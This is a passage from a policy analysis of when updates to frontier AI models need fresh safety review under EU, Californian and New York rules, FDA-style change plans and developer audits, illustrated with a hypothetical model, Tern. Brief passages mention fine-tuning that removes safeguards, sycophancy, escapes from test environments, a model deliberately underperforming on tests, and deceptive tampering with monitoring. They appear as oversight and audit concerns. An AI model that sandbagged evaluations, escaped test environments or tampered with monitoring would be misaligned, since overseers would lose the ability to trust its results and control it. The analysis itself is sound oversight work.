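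The Commission made the threshold proportional because the same training takes more compute on a larger model. Training Tern on another 10^12 tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a model with a tenth as many active parameters would need a tenth as much. A fixed threshold would have made it easier to modify small models heavily without taking on any duties.

The original developer and the outside company are treated differently because only the developer already has duties for the model. Tern's developer must keep assessing Tern whether or not an update counts as a new model, while the outside company has no such duty until it becomes a provider. The Commission also considers that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the systemic risk. The work therefore falls to the company that made the change and knows most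 about it.

A company that crosses the threshold with a model like Tern must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its technical documentation and training-data summary need to cover only the modification. If the company fine-tunes Tern through the developer's API, it may be unclear whether the company or the developer is the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

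Compute is a poor guide to the danger of a modification. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request by fine-tuning it on ten examples, using negligible compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. But a company that relied on the figure would have little reason to expect this. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

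Until more of them do, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. Under the Code, the developer's safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. This is a heavy requirement for a developer that publishes its model's weights, but it is justified because there may be no one else with a duty to test what people make from them.

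A separate rule in the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification produces a high-risk system may become that system's provider. A company could therefore take on duties by putting Tern to a new use, even without training it.

### When the justification no longer holds

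The Code of Practice has a more useful test for when to look at a model again. Under the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report justifying in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined".

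The Code gives several examples of such grounds. A condition on the developer's list may have been met. The model's abilities or tendencies may have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, or it may have gained tools or inference compute (the computing power it can use to answer). People may have started using it in a materially different way. The model or a similar one may have been involved in a serious incident or near miss. New evidence may show that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

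A review can become due even if nobody has changed the model. Suppose Tern's developer judged the model's hacking ability acceptable after tests with one million tokens per task, and researchers then showed that similar models keep improving up to 50 million tokens per task. Tern would be the same, but the one-million-token tests would no longer support the developer's conclusion. The NRC's rules for reactors reflect a similar idea, since they cover changes to the safety calculations as well as to the plant.

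If a developer has to update its report because of its own deliberate change to the model, it must finish both the report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. If the reason for the update comes from outside, it has a "reasonable" time to finish. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so if every monthly update to Tern included a material change, the evaluators would be almost permanently busy. To keep to that schedule, the developer would have to reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which the Code allows.

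The developer should send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of its internal approval. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first supplies an interim report. The developer isn't requesting permission with either report, and the updated model may already be on sale when officials read about it.

A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, even without a particular trigger. The developer can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

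The main weakness of Measure 7.6 is that nobody has defined "materially" as a number. A developer can set a number in its own list of conditions. Suppose Tern's developer accepts the hacking risk in its report because Tern solves 60% of a set of puzzles with 50 million tokens, and commits to a new assessment if the score exceeds 65%. Tern gains about three points each time its token budget doubles, so one doubling would take it to about 63%, and a second to about 66%, which would require an updated report. If the report had mentioned only "a significant increase in hacking ability", outsiders could not tell whether either doubling counted.

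A developer can also lack reasonable grounds because it did not run the right test. In April 2025, before the Code existed, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so its formal results did not show that the GPT-4o update had materially changed the model's behaviour. The expert testers' unease might have been sufficient grounds under Measure 7.6, but a developer in a hurry could easily have argued otherwise.

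### Versions that are similarly safe

The Code reduces some duties for a version that is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. Such a "similarly safe or safer model" must meet the three conditions in Appendix 2.2, which concern new ways of causing harm, scores on quick benchmarks, and known differences that would materially raise the risk. The developer applies these conditions to each systemic risk separately.

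The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. An update that improved only Tern's chemistry skills could meet the conditions for cyberattacks but fail them for chemical weapons.

The Code calls the version used for comparison a safe reference model. This model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have the report on that assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can also be used. In either case, the developer needs detailed knowledge of the model and must have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

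If Tern's new version qualifies for a given risk, its developer does not have to arrange outside evaluations for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. But the developer must still update its report whenever its justification for accepting a risk no longer holds.

The appendix does not prevent gradual drift, because it does not require a developer to keep using the same reference model. Each version of Tern could be assessed and then become the reference for the next one.

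If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months under the Code to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a new transparency report no later than the release of a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law defines 12 terms, including "deploy", "property" and "model weight", but it does not define "substantially modified", the phrase that determines whether a changed model needs a new report.

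Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. These companies therefore write their own test. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

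The law puts some limits on this freedom by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. A large developer can change its definition, but if this is a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could still narrow its definition shortly before an update that the old one would have covered, as long as it met these publication requirements.

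The transparency report may contain little new testing, because large developers only have to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a framework does not call for a new assessment after a given change, the developer does not have to carry one out for the report.

It is also unclear whether a substantial modification can include changes outside the weights. The law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which might include its prompt and tools. But it identifies a frontier model by its training compute and counts further training towards the total, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking mainly of the weights. For example, the law's wording alone does not settle whether Anthropic made a substantial modification when it added a new biology classifier for Fable 5.

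New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no such requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act adds a transparency report modelled on California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

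The New York State Assembly's version of the amendments, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same phrase about substantially modified models and also leaves it undefined. Large developers must again explain how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, but New York requires them to do so "in detail". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework.

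New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules for carrying out the act. The office could define a substantial modification, for example by listing changes that always count. The act requires large developers to renew a separate disclosure statement after any "material change", but this means a change to information such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so retraining Tern would not count.

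### The developers' own triggers

The state laws rely on company frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters a great deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published safety policies. A company may also have more than one document. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) separates the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

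Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements. Anthropic no longer uses this numerical trigger, though people still sometimes cite it.

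A further 6 × 10^25 FLOP would raise Tern's total from 1.8 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^26, an increase of only a third. The fourfold rule would not have applied unless the training methods were much more efficient than before. The six-month rule would have applied to a series of monthly updates, so it is the more useful half of the old test for a model like Tern.

Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it is supposed to explain how the model affects the previous report's analysis. Risk Reports remain central to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

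Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards do not address. One example is a small update that brings unexpectedly large gains. Another is a change in how people can use a model, such as releasing the weights or adding significant features, if the change means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. This test is close to the European one, and it can cover a change that does not alter the weights.

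Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. An update that made a model less honest without making it more capable might not meet that condition.

All three companies now rely on judgements about what is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". A compute multiple is cruder, but an outsider could check it, at least roughly, more easily than a company's opinion that an improvement was not significant.

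### Tern under every test

Suppose Tern's developer has signed the Code, earns more than $500 million a year and has no model on the market more capable than Tern. After the review, someone makes one of the following eight changes. The prompt edit is a routine change of wording, the safety fine-tune is meant to strengthen refusals, and each of the 12 monthly updates uses 10^24 FLOP. The outside company starts from Tern's base model. For the state laws, the table uses the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified" because the developer's own definition could differ.

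| Change to Tern | New model in the EU? | Updated report under the Code? | "Similarly safe or safer"? | New report in California and New York? | New assessment under OpenAI's or Google's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | No | Only if behaviour changes materially | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Small safety fine-tune | No | Probably not | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP stage by Tern's developer | No | Almost certainly | No, if dangerous abilities improve | Likely | Likely |
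| The same stage by another company | Yes | The company needs its own report | No, if dangerous abilities improve | Probably not | Depends on that company's policy |
| New tools | No | If they materially extend what Tern can do | Unlikely | Unclear | OpenAI: if old findings no longer apply. Google: if performance rises materially |
| Doubled inference compute | No | If the gain is material | Only if the gain is minor | Unclear | If the gain is significant |
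| Quantisation by the developer | No | Probably not | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Twelve small updates | No | When the total change is material, and at least every six months | Depends on the reference version | Unclear | When the total gain is significant |

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't fit neatly into the last column because Anthropic publishes them on a schedule. A report could cover changes to its models since the previous report, several months after customers started using the changed models.

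The sharpest disagreement is over the large training stage. In Europe, the same computation creates a new model when another company runs it, but not when Tern's developer does. In practice, both cases require a fresh assessment before release, provided the outside company has also signed the Code, so the main difference is who does the work.

The American state laws come close to reversing the result. Tern's developer would probably have to publish a new transparency report. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, and the outside company has used only 6 × 10^25 of its own. The laws count the original training run when deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but the natural reading is that a frontier developer must have supplied that much compute itself. On that reading, the outside company could release a much more capable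 Tern without having to publish a report under either law.

A rule based only on a model's weights would miss new tools and extra inference compute. The Code rightly mentions both by name, because Mythos 5's score on professional documents rose by about 15 points with tools. Whether the state laws cover these changes depends on how each developer defines a modification.

Quantisation and a small safety fine-tune count as minor under all the tests, although both would change the hash of the weights. That seems right as a starting assumption, because requiring a full review of every safety fix would encourage developers to leave known faults in place. OpenAI limited the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday night by changing the prompt, and no sensible rule would have made it wait four weeks. But well-meant training can go wrong, as when fine-tuning on secure code lowered the alignment scores of two Qwen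 models. A developer could therefore release an urgent fix immediately and repeat the main tests over the following days.

### How much the developer decides

In most rows of the table, the answer depends on a judgement the developer makes first. Even the one-third rule, which looks like simple arithmetic, uses the companies' own estimates of their compute. Under the Code, the developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier justification has failed, and it chooses the benchmarks for comparing versions. In California, a large developer writes its own definition of a substantial modification and then applies it.

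Self-classification is normal in other industries. Reactor operators also decide first whether a change needs permission, and regulators could not realistically make every such decision. But the operators apply the NRC's criteria and must document their decisions, so an inspector can look for changes that an operator wrongly treated as minor.

The rules for AI are weaker on this point. The Code requires a changelog for each updated report, but this leaves out the worrying cases, where the developer decided that no update was necessary. Developers must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Officials could read this requirement as covering decisions not to reassess a model, though the Code does not explicitly include them.

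The AI Office would learn much more from a regular list of every change that a developer classified as immaterial, with test scores for the reviewed version and the current one. For Tern, such a list might have 12 entries a year and take an official an afternoon to read. A developer that released a new checkpoint every five hours would produce more than 1,700 entries a year, too many to check one by one.

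## Approving a plan for future changes

A regulator could approve some updates in advance instead of judging each one separately. In a change plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the regulator approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without asking again, as long as they pass their tests. Any other change needs a new approval.

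### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves such plans for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a device maker needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That discourages makers from retraining their software, even when new data would improve it. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's latest guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It asks for the same three parts as the 2024 edition, which explains them as follows.

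The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends that the plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more patients or accepting images from a new brand of scanner. The maker should also state how often it will update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

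The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the engineers who do the retraining. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which helps to catch gradual drift as well as sudden declines. If a change fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan and test again. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a way to return devices to an earlier version.

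The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes might affect one another and what they would do together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why this matters, since its adjustments looked beneficial separately but together made the model sycophantic.

A maker that departs significantly from its plan without a new submission is breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized. To show what a plan doesn't cover, the FDA gives the invented example of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker has a plan to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. After retraining, the maker notices that the software can also predict when a patient will become unstable. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

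### How one device changed under its plan

Fibresolve, a device made by Imvaria, has such a plan. The device analyses CT scans of the lungs to help specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Its output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the evidence for the original version. Imvaria tested it on 300 patients whose diagnoses specialists had already settled. Among the 137 with scans of the required quality, the device flagged 55% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and did not flag 82% of those without it (its specificity). The FDA found only a "small probable benefit". It disagreed with Imvaria's choice of pass marks, and it required a further study because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern ones.

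The FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025. Under the plan, Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, add training data, and give the model other information about the patient along with the scan. Each new version must perform at least about as well as before, by the statistical standards of the original tests.

Imvaria has since used the plan to develop a second version, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Under the protocol, the comparison had to rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity.

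| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since the lower end of each range is well above −10. The study does not show that version 2 is better, because the gain in sensitivity comes from correctly identifying three more patients. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, accept that the two versions are not statistically distinguishable.

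The case also shows two weaknesses of change plans. First, a ten-point margin is generous for a device that originally found only 41% of cases. Second, a plan that reuses the original tests keeps their faults. Imvaria tested the new version on the same patients, so the FDA's doubts about the old scans apply equally to it, although it helps that Imvaria kept these patients out of its training data.

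The stated use still limits what Imvaria can do. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention research in which a version of Fibresolve predicted deaths from lung disease. Imvaria would presumably need a new authorisation to sell that function, since the approved use is diagnosis.

### Cars, aircraft and weapons

Vehicle regulators have focused on tracking software versions. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers both the vehicle and the manufacturer's system for managing updates. The manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software relevant to a vehicle's type approval. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions a number covers. Before each update, the manufacturer must also assess whether the change affects the existing approval or requires an extension. The testing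 company UL explains that the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails.

The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and its coverage is still expanding. Newly registered trailers in the European Union have needed an update management system since July 2026, according to *What is R156?* by the brake manufacturer Haldex. In May 2026, a UN working party was still discussing how the numbers should apply to components with their own approvals, according to the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

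An identification number of this kind would suit Tern well. It could stand for the whole inventory of the deployed system, so that everyone knew which combination the reviewer had approved. But nobody could tell from the number whether a new combination was safe. The manufacturer judges that first, as AI developers do now.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Because learned AI doesn't change, the FAA can assess it much like other software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which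 covered only models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's roadmap, first released in August 2024 according to FAA (2024) slides, is not a binding rule.

Tern counts as learned AI because its weights stay frozen between updates. A model that gets new weights every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, technically counts too. The distinction is too coarse for frontier models unless the regulator also limits how often the developer may replace the frozen weights. The FDA is more open to software that keeps learning. It will consider plans for devices that retrain themselves automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far those devices can change.

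The US military has the most detailed rules on what to retest. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt and the requirement can be waived for urgent military need.

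After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must be tested to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. The department uses automated tests where it can. Testers also look for new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in). The department's testing director can require extra tests of each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

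A modified weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Officials compare its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Comparing expected countermeasures is useful for AI models too, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

The directive would be hard to apply directly to Tern. Engineers can list the operating states of a missile, such as searching or tracking, but nobody has a similar list for a language model. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of Tern whose only capability was hacking.

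### Why a frontier model is harder to plan for

Fibresolve gives one of two answers to a single question, and Imvaria can compare those answers with known diagnoses. Because this test covers nearly everything the device is for, the FDA can approve a change without knowing exactly what the new model will look like. Tern has no fixed list of uses. Its users may ask it to write software, explain a contract or discuss an illness, and no test set could cover every use.

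The FDA's requirement to stay within the intended use would therefore be of little use for Tern. If the intended use were "general assistance", almost any change would qualify. If it were a list of specific tasks, routine training would keep producing abilities outside the list, like the prediction ability in the hospital monitor, and each would need a new submission.

Developers also can't describe many of their changes precisely enough for a change plan. "Retrain on 1,000 more scans from the same type of patient" is a specific change with a predictable purpose, but "Give the model a more intuitive personality", roughly what OpenAI wanted from its GPT-4o update, is neither specific nor easy to test. Even for medical devices, change plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate theirs, according to *The proposed reform of the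 Medical Device Regulation*, an article on proposals to add change plans to European device law. The AI Act already has a similar exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

A narrower plan could avoid some of these problems. The regulator could approve limits on a few named dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and let the developer make any modest change that stays within them. The regulator wouldn't need to know that an updated Tern is good at everything. If an update exceeded a limit, the developer would have to withdraw it automatically. Such a plan resembles the functional baseline of a weapons programme, because it fixes what the system may do and lets the developer decide how.

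This is a good reply to the objection about uses, because a test of hacking ability can be informative even if nobody can list everything else Tern does. But testing works only for dangers that the regulator has thought of and can measure. For example, a plan that covered only hacking and biological weapons would have allowed the GPT-4o update.

### A change plan for Tern

Tern's plan could use the FDA's three parts. The description of modifications would allow, each month, one training update of up to 10^24 FLOP, and at any time, changes to the prompt and classifiers, and quantised builds. The plan would require a new review for new tools, a budget above 50 million tokens per task, wider access to a version with fewer safeguards, or publication of the weights.

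The modification protocol would set a ceiling for each named danger. The figures below are invented, like Tern itself.

| Danger | Version to test | Reviewed Tern | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Helpful-only, no classifiers, 50 million tokens per puzzle | Solves 60% of puzzles | 65% |
| Biological weapons | Helpful-only, no classifiers | Completes 20% of tasks | 25% |
| Harmful answers | Release version with all safeguards | 2% of dangerous requests | 3% |
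| Escape from a test environment | Release version with its tools | None in 3,000 runs | No confirmed escapes |

The developer would run these tests on every training update. After a change to the prompt or classifiers, it would repeat only the tests of the release version, since the other two versions do not use those safeguards. Outside testers would keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly, so that the developer could not train Tern to pass them. The developer would also compare each update with both the reviewed version and the version in use.

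The protocol has to allow for chance. Suppose an update passes only if the developer can be about 95% confident that Tern's true score is below the ceiling. The upper limit of the estimate is approximately:

upper limit = p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured score and n is the number of puzzles. With 71 puzzles, the number in the cybersecurity tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, a score of 60% gives an upper limit of almost 70%, so Tern would fail against a 65% ceiling even if it hadn't changed. The developer would need about 800 puzzles for an unchanged Tern to pass nine times out of ten. Even then, the hacking test alone would block about one harmless update a year.

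A test of that size would take at most about 3% of the compute for the update. If every attempt used its full token budget, 800 puzzles would take 4 × 10^10 tokens, or about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP at two operations per active parameter for each token. But if the developer released a checkpoint every five hours, testing all 144 in a month would take about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, several times the month's allowance for training. The plan should therefore not allow such frequent updates unless someone finds a test that needs much less compute.

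An update that passed would go to a small share of users first. The service would automatically restore the previous version if an escape was confirmed, or if a daily sample of the dangerous requests showed harmful answers well above the ceiling. It would have to restore the whole inventory, not only the weights, because a probe like Fable 5's would not work with a different model.

Even an immediate rollback can't take back instructions that someone has already copied, and it doesn't fix a fault that the previous version shares. If researchers found a new jailbreak that worked on every version of Tern, the developer would have to fix the safeguards or suspend the service.

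The impact assessment would explain how the permitted changes might combine. A training update that adds three points to Tern's hacking score and a slightly looser classifier might each be acceptable alone, but together they could give an ordinary user much more help with an attack. The assessment should also explain what would make the plan out of date. For example, the plan could lapse after six months, or as soon as outside testers found a method that brought the reviewed version of Tern above a ceiling. Such a finding would mean that the old scores had underestimated the danger and that each later update had passed against a misleading baseline.

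A low score could also be misleading, because reviewers could not rule out that Tern had recognised the tests and performed below its ability. The plan would therefore be safer if its ceilings were well below the level at which Tern became seriously dangerous. A developer whose model was already close to that level should have to request a review of each training update.

The plan also needs a rule for changes that the tests do not cover. If staff or testers noticed an important new ability or a worrying change in behaviour of this kind, the developer would have to hold the update and tell the regulator. Under this rule, the expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update would have been enough to stop it. The rule is weaker than a numerical ceiling because it depends on people noticing and reporting these changes.

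Finally, Tern's developer would need a reason to accept the plan. Device makers want change plans because without one they need a new FDA submission for each significant change. Neither Europe nor California requires permission before a developer updates a frontier model, so an approved plan would save Tern's developer very little. A legislature that wanted such plans would have to require approval for significant updates, or let a developer with an approved plan skip another duty, such as a full reassessment.

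## Reviewing the developer instead of the model

A change plan covers only one model, so a regulator that relied on such plans would have to approve Tern, then its successor, and keep deciding whether each update had gone beyond the plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company that builds the models instead, which would avoid most of these decisions.

### The case for regulating developers

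A law about models has to describe the models it covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any technical description will soon be out of date. Few officials have the expertise to follow the methods closely enough to keep revising it. The companies are easier to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten at the frontier in the United States and expect that group and its spending to change much more slowly than the models.

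They also point out that developers increasingly combine models. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them would exceed a compute threshold alone. In another example, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. A reviewer who tested each model separately might approve both, and the danger would appear only when the developer let them work together.

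Other risks come from how a company operates rather than from any model. A foreign government could steal a company's unpublished training method and use it to build its own models. A company could fail to vet its staff and hire a saboteur, or its managers could quietly abolish an internal safety check. Testing Tern could not reveal any of these failures.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to large developers and their activities as a whole. They compare AI companies with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not normally become riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits Tern, because its developer runs it and updates it every month. It fits published weights less well, because the developer no longer controls them.

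Anthropic's training faults support the argument for reviewing the developer, because the same error exposed the written reasoning of three models to the reward. An inspector who found the error in the company's training process could have protected the later models too.

### Choosing whom to cover and what to inspect

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could instead count only spending on compute or combine several tests. A spending test avoids disputes about how to count training compute, but accountants would have to decide which spending on salaries and chips counts as AI research.

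Suppose Tern's developer rents its 50,000 chips for $2 an hour each. If pre-training takes 56 days, it costs about $134 million, and reinforcement learning adds about $67 million at the same cost per operation. A company that trained Tern and did little else would spend far less than $1 billion. The largest developers also pay for research staff, experiments and many other models, so the test would still cover them.

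Legislators can choose what triggers a review separately from what the review examines. A law could use the $1 billion test to choose companies and then have inspectors examine only the final weights of each model. Or it could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and inspect that company's security and management. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a compute trigger combined with inspection of the company could be a sensible intermediate step, though they would prefer to base the trigger on the company as well. Their point about the pace of change mainly supports a company-based trigger, while their points about combined models and stolen secrets support inspecting the company.

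They advise caution about using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Under their approach, a covered developer might report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This would remove the need to decide whether an updated Tern was a new model, but someone would still have to decide whether a gain was "substantial", which is much the same judgement as deciding whether a change is material under the European Code. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such problems remain, but attribute them to the difficulty of measuring AI's risks rather than to the law's definitions.

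### What an inspector would examine

Brundage and colleagues, who include both Ball and Ramakrishnan, describe in detail how such an inspection could work. They want auditors to examine a company's models and products, its computing hardware, and its governance (who makes decisions, on what evidence and under what pressures). They warn that an audit of a single component can be accurate and still mislead. The auditor might test the safest product while a riskier model is in use elsewhere, or test settings that the company later changes. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company might also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights exposed.

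An inspector at Tern's developer could first check the testing procedures by rerunning a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether the reported scores are right and whether staff left out unfavourable ones. Change records would show who altered the training data, prompt or classifiers, when, and what tests followed. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. If Tern's staff had to reconstruct a year of monthly updates from memory, they could easily leave out an important one.

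For security, the inspector would check who can copy the weights or read unpublished research. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. The inspector would also ask which unreleased models the staff use, what systems those models can reach, and whether testing finished before internal use began. Records of chip use could help, since the developer would need to explain any large block of computing time that matched no declared training run or product.

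Decision rights are the rules about who can stop a training run, approve a release or overrule a warning. An inspector would compare the written rules with staff interviews and past decisions. For example, an inspector at OpenAI in April 2025 could have asked who had the authority to hold back the GPT-4o update when expert testers had doubts.

The parts of a company change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor prompts and other settings continuously.

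### How much an audit can establish

The confidence an audit deserves depends largely on its length and the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test one system through an API, read selected documents and interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
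| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Rerun some of the company's tests, examine logs and interview staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any model or decision, monitor continuously and account for computing use | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
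| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Use several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised chips |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding concerns one product, and the auditor has taken most of the company's statements on trust. Review of the developer therefore starts at level 2, where an auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model.

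Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost about half a per cent as much as training Tern. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

### What developers have promised

Auditors also need a standard to measure the developer against, and one option is its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives each developer's overall score and its score for risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audits.

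| Developer | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 51% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that matches the best of the twelve on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, particularly on governance.

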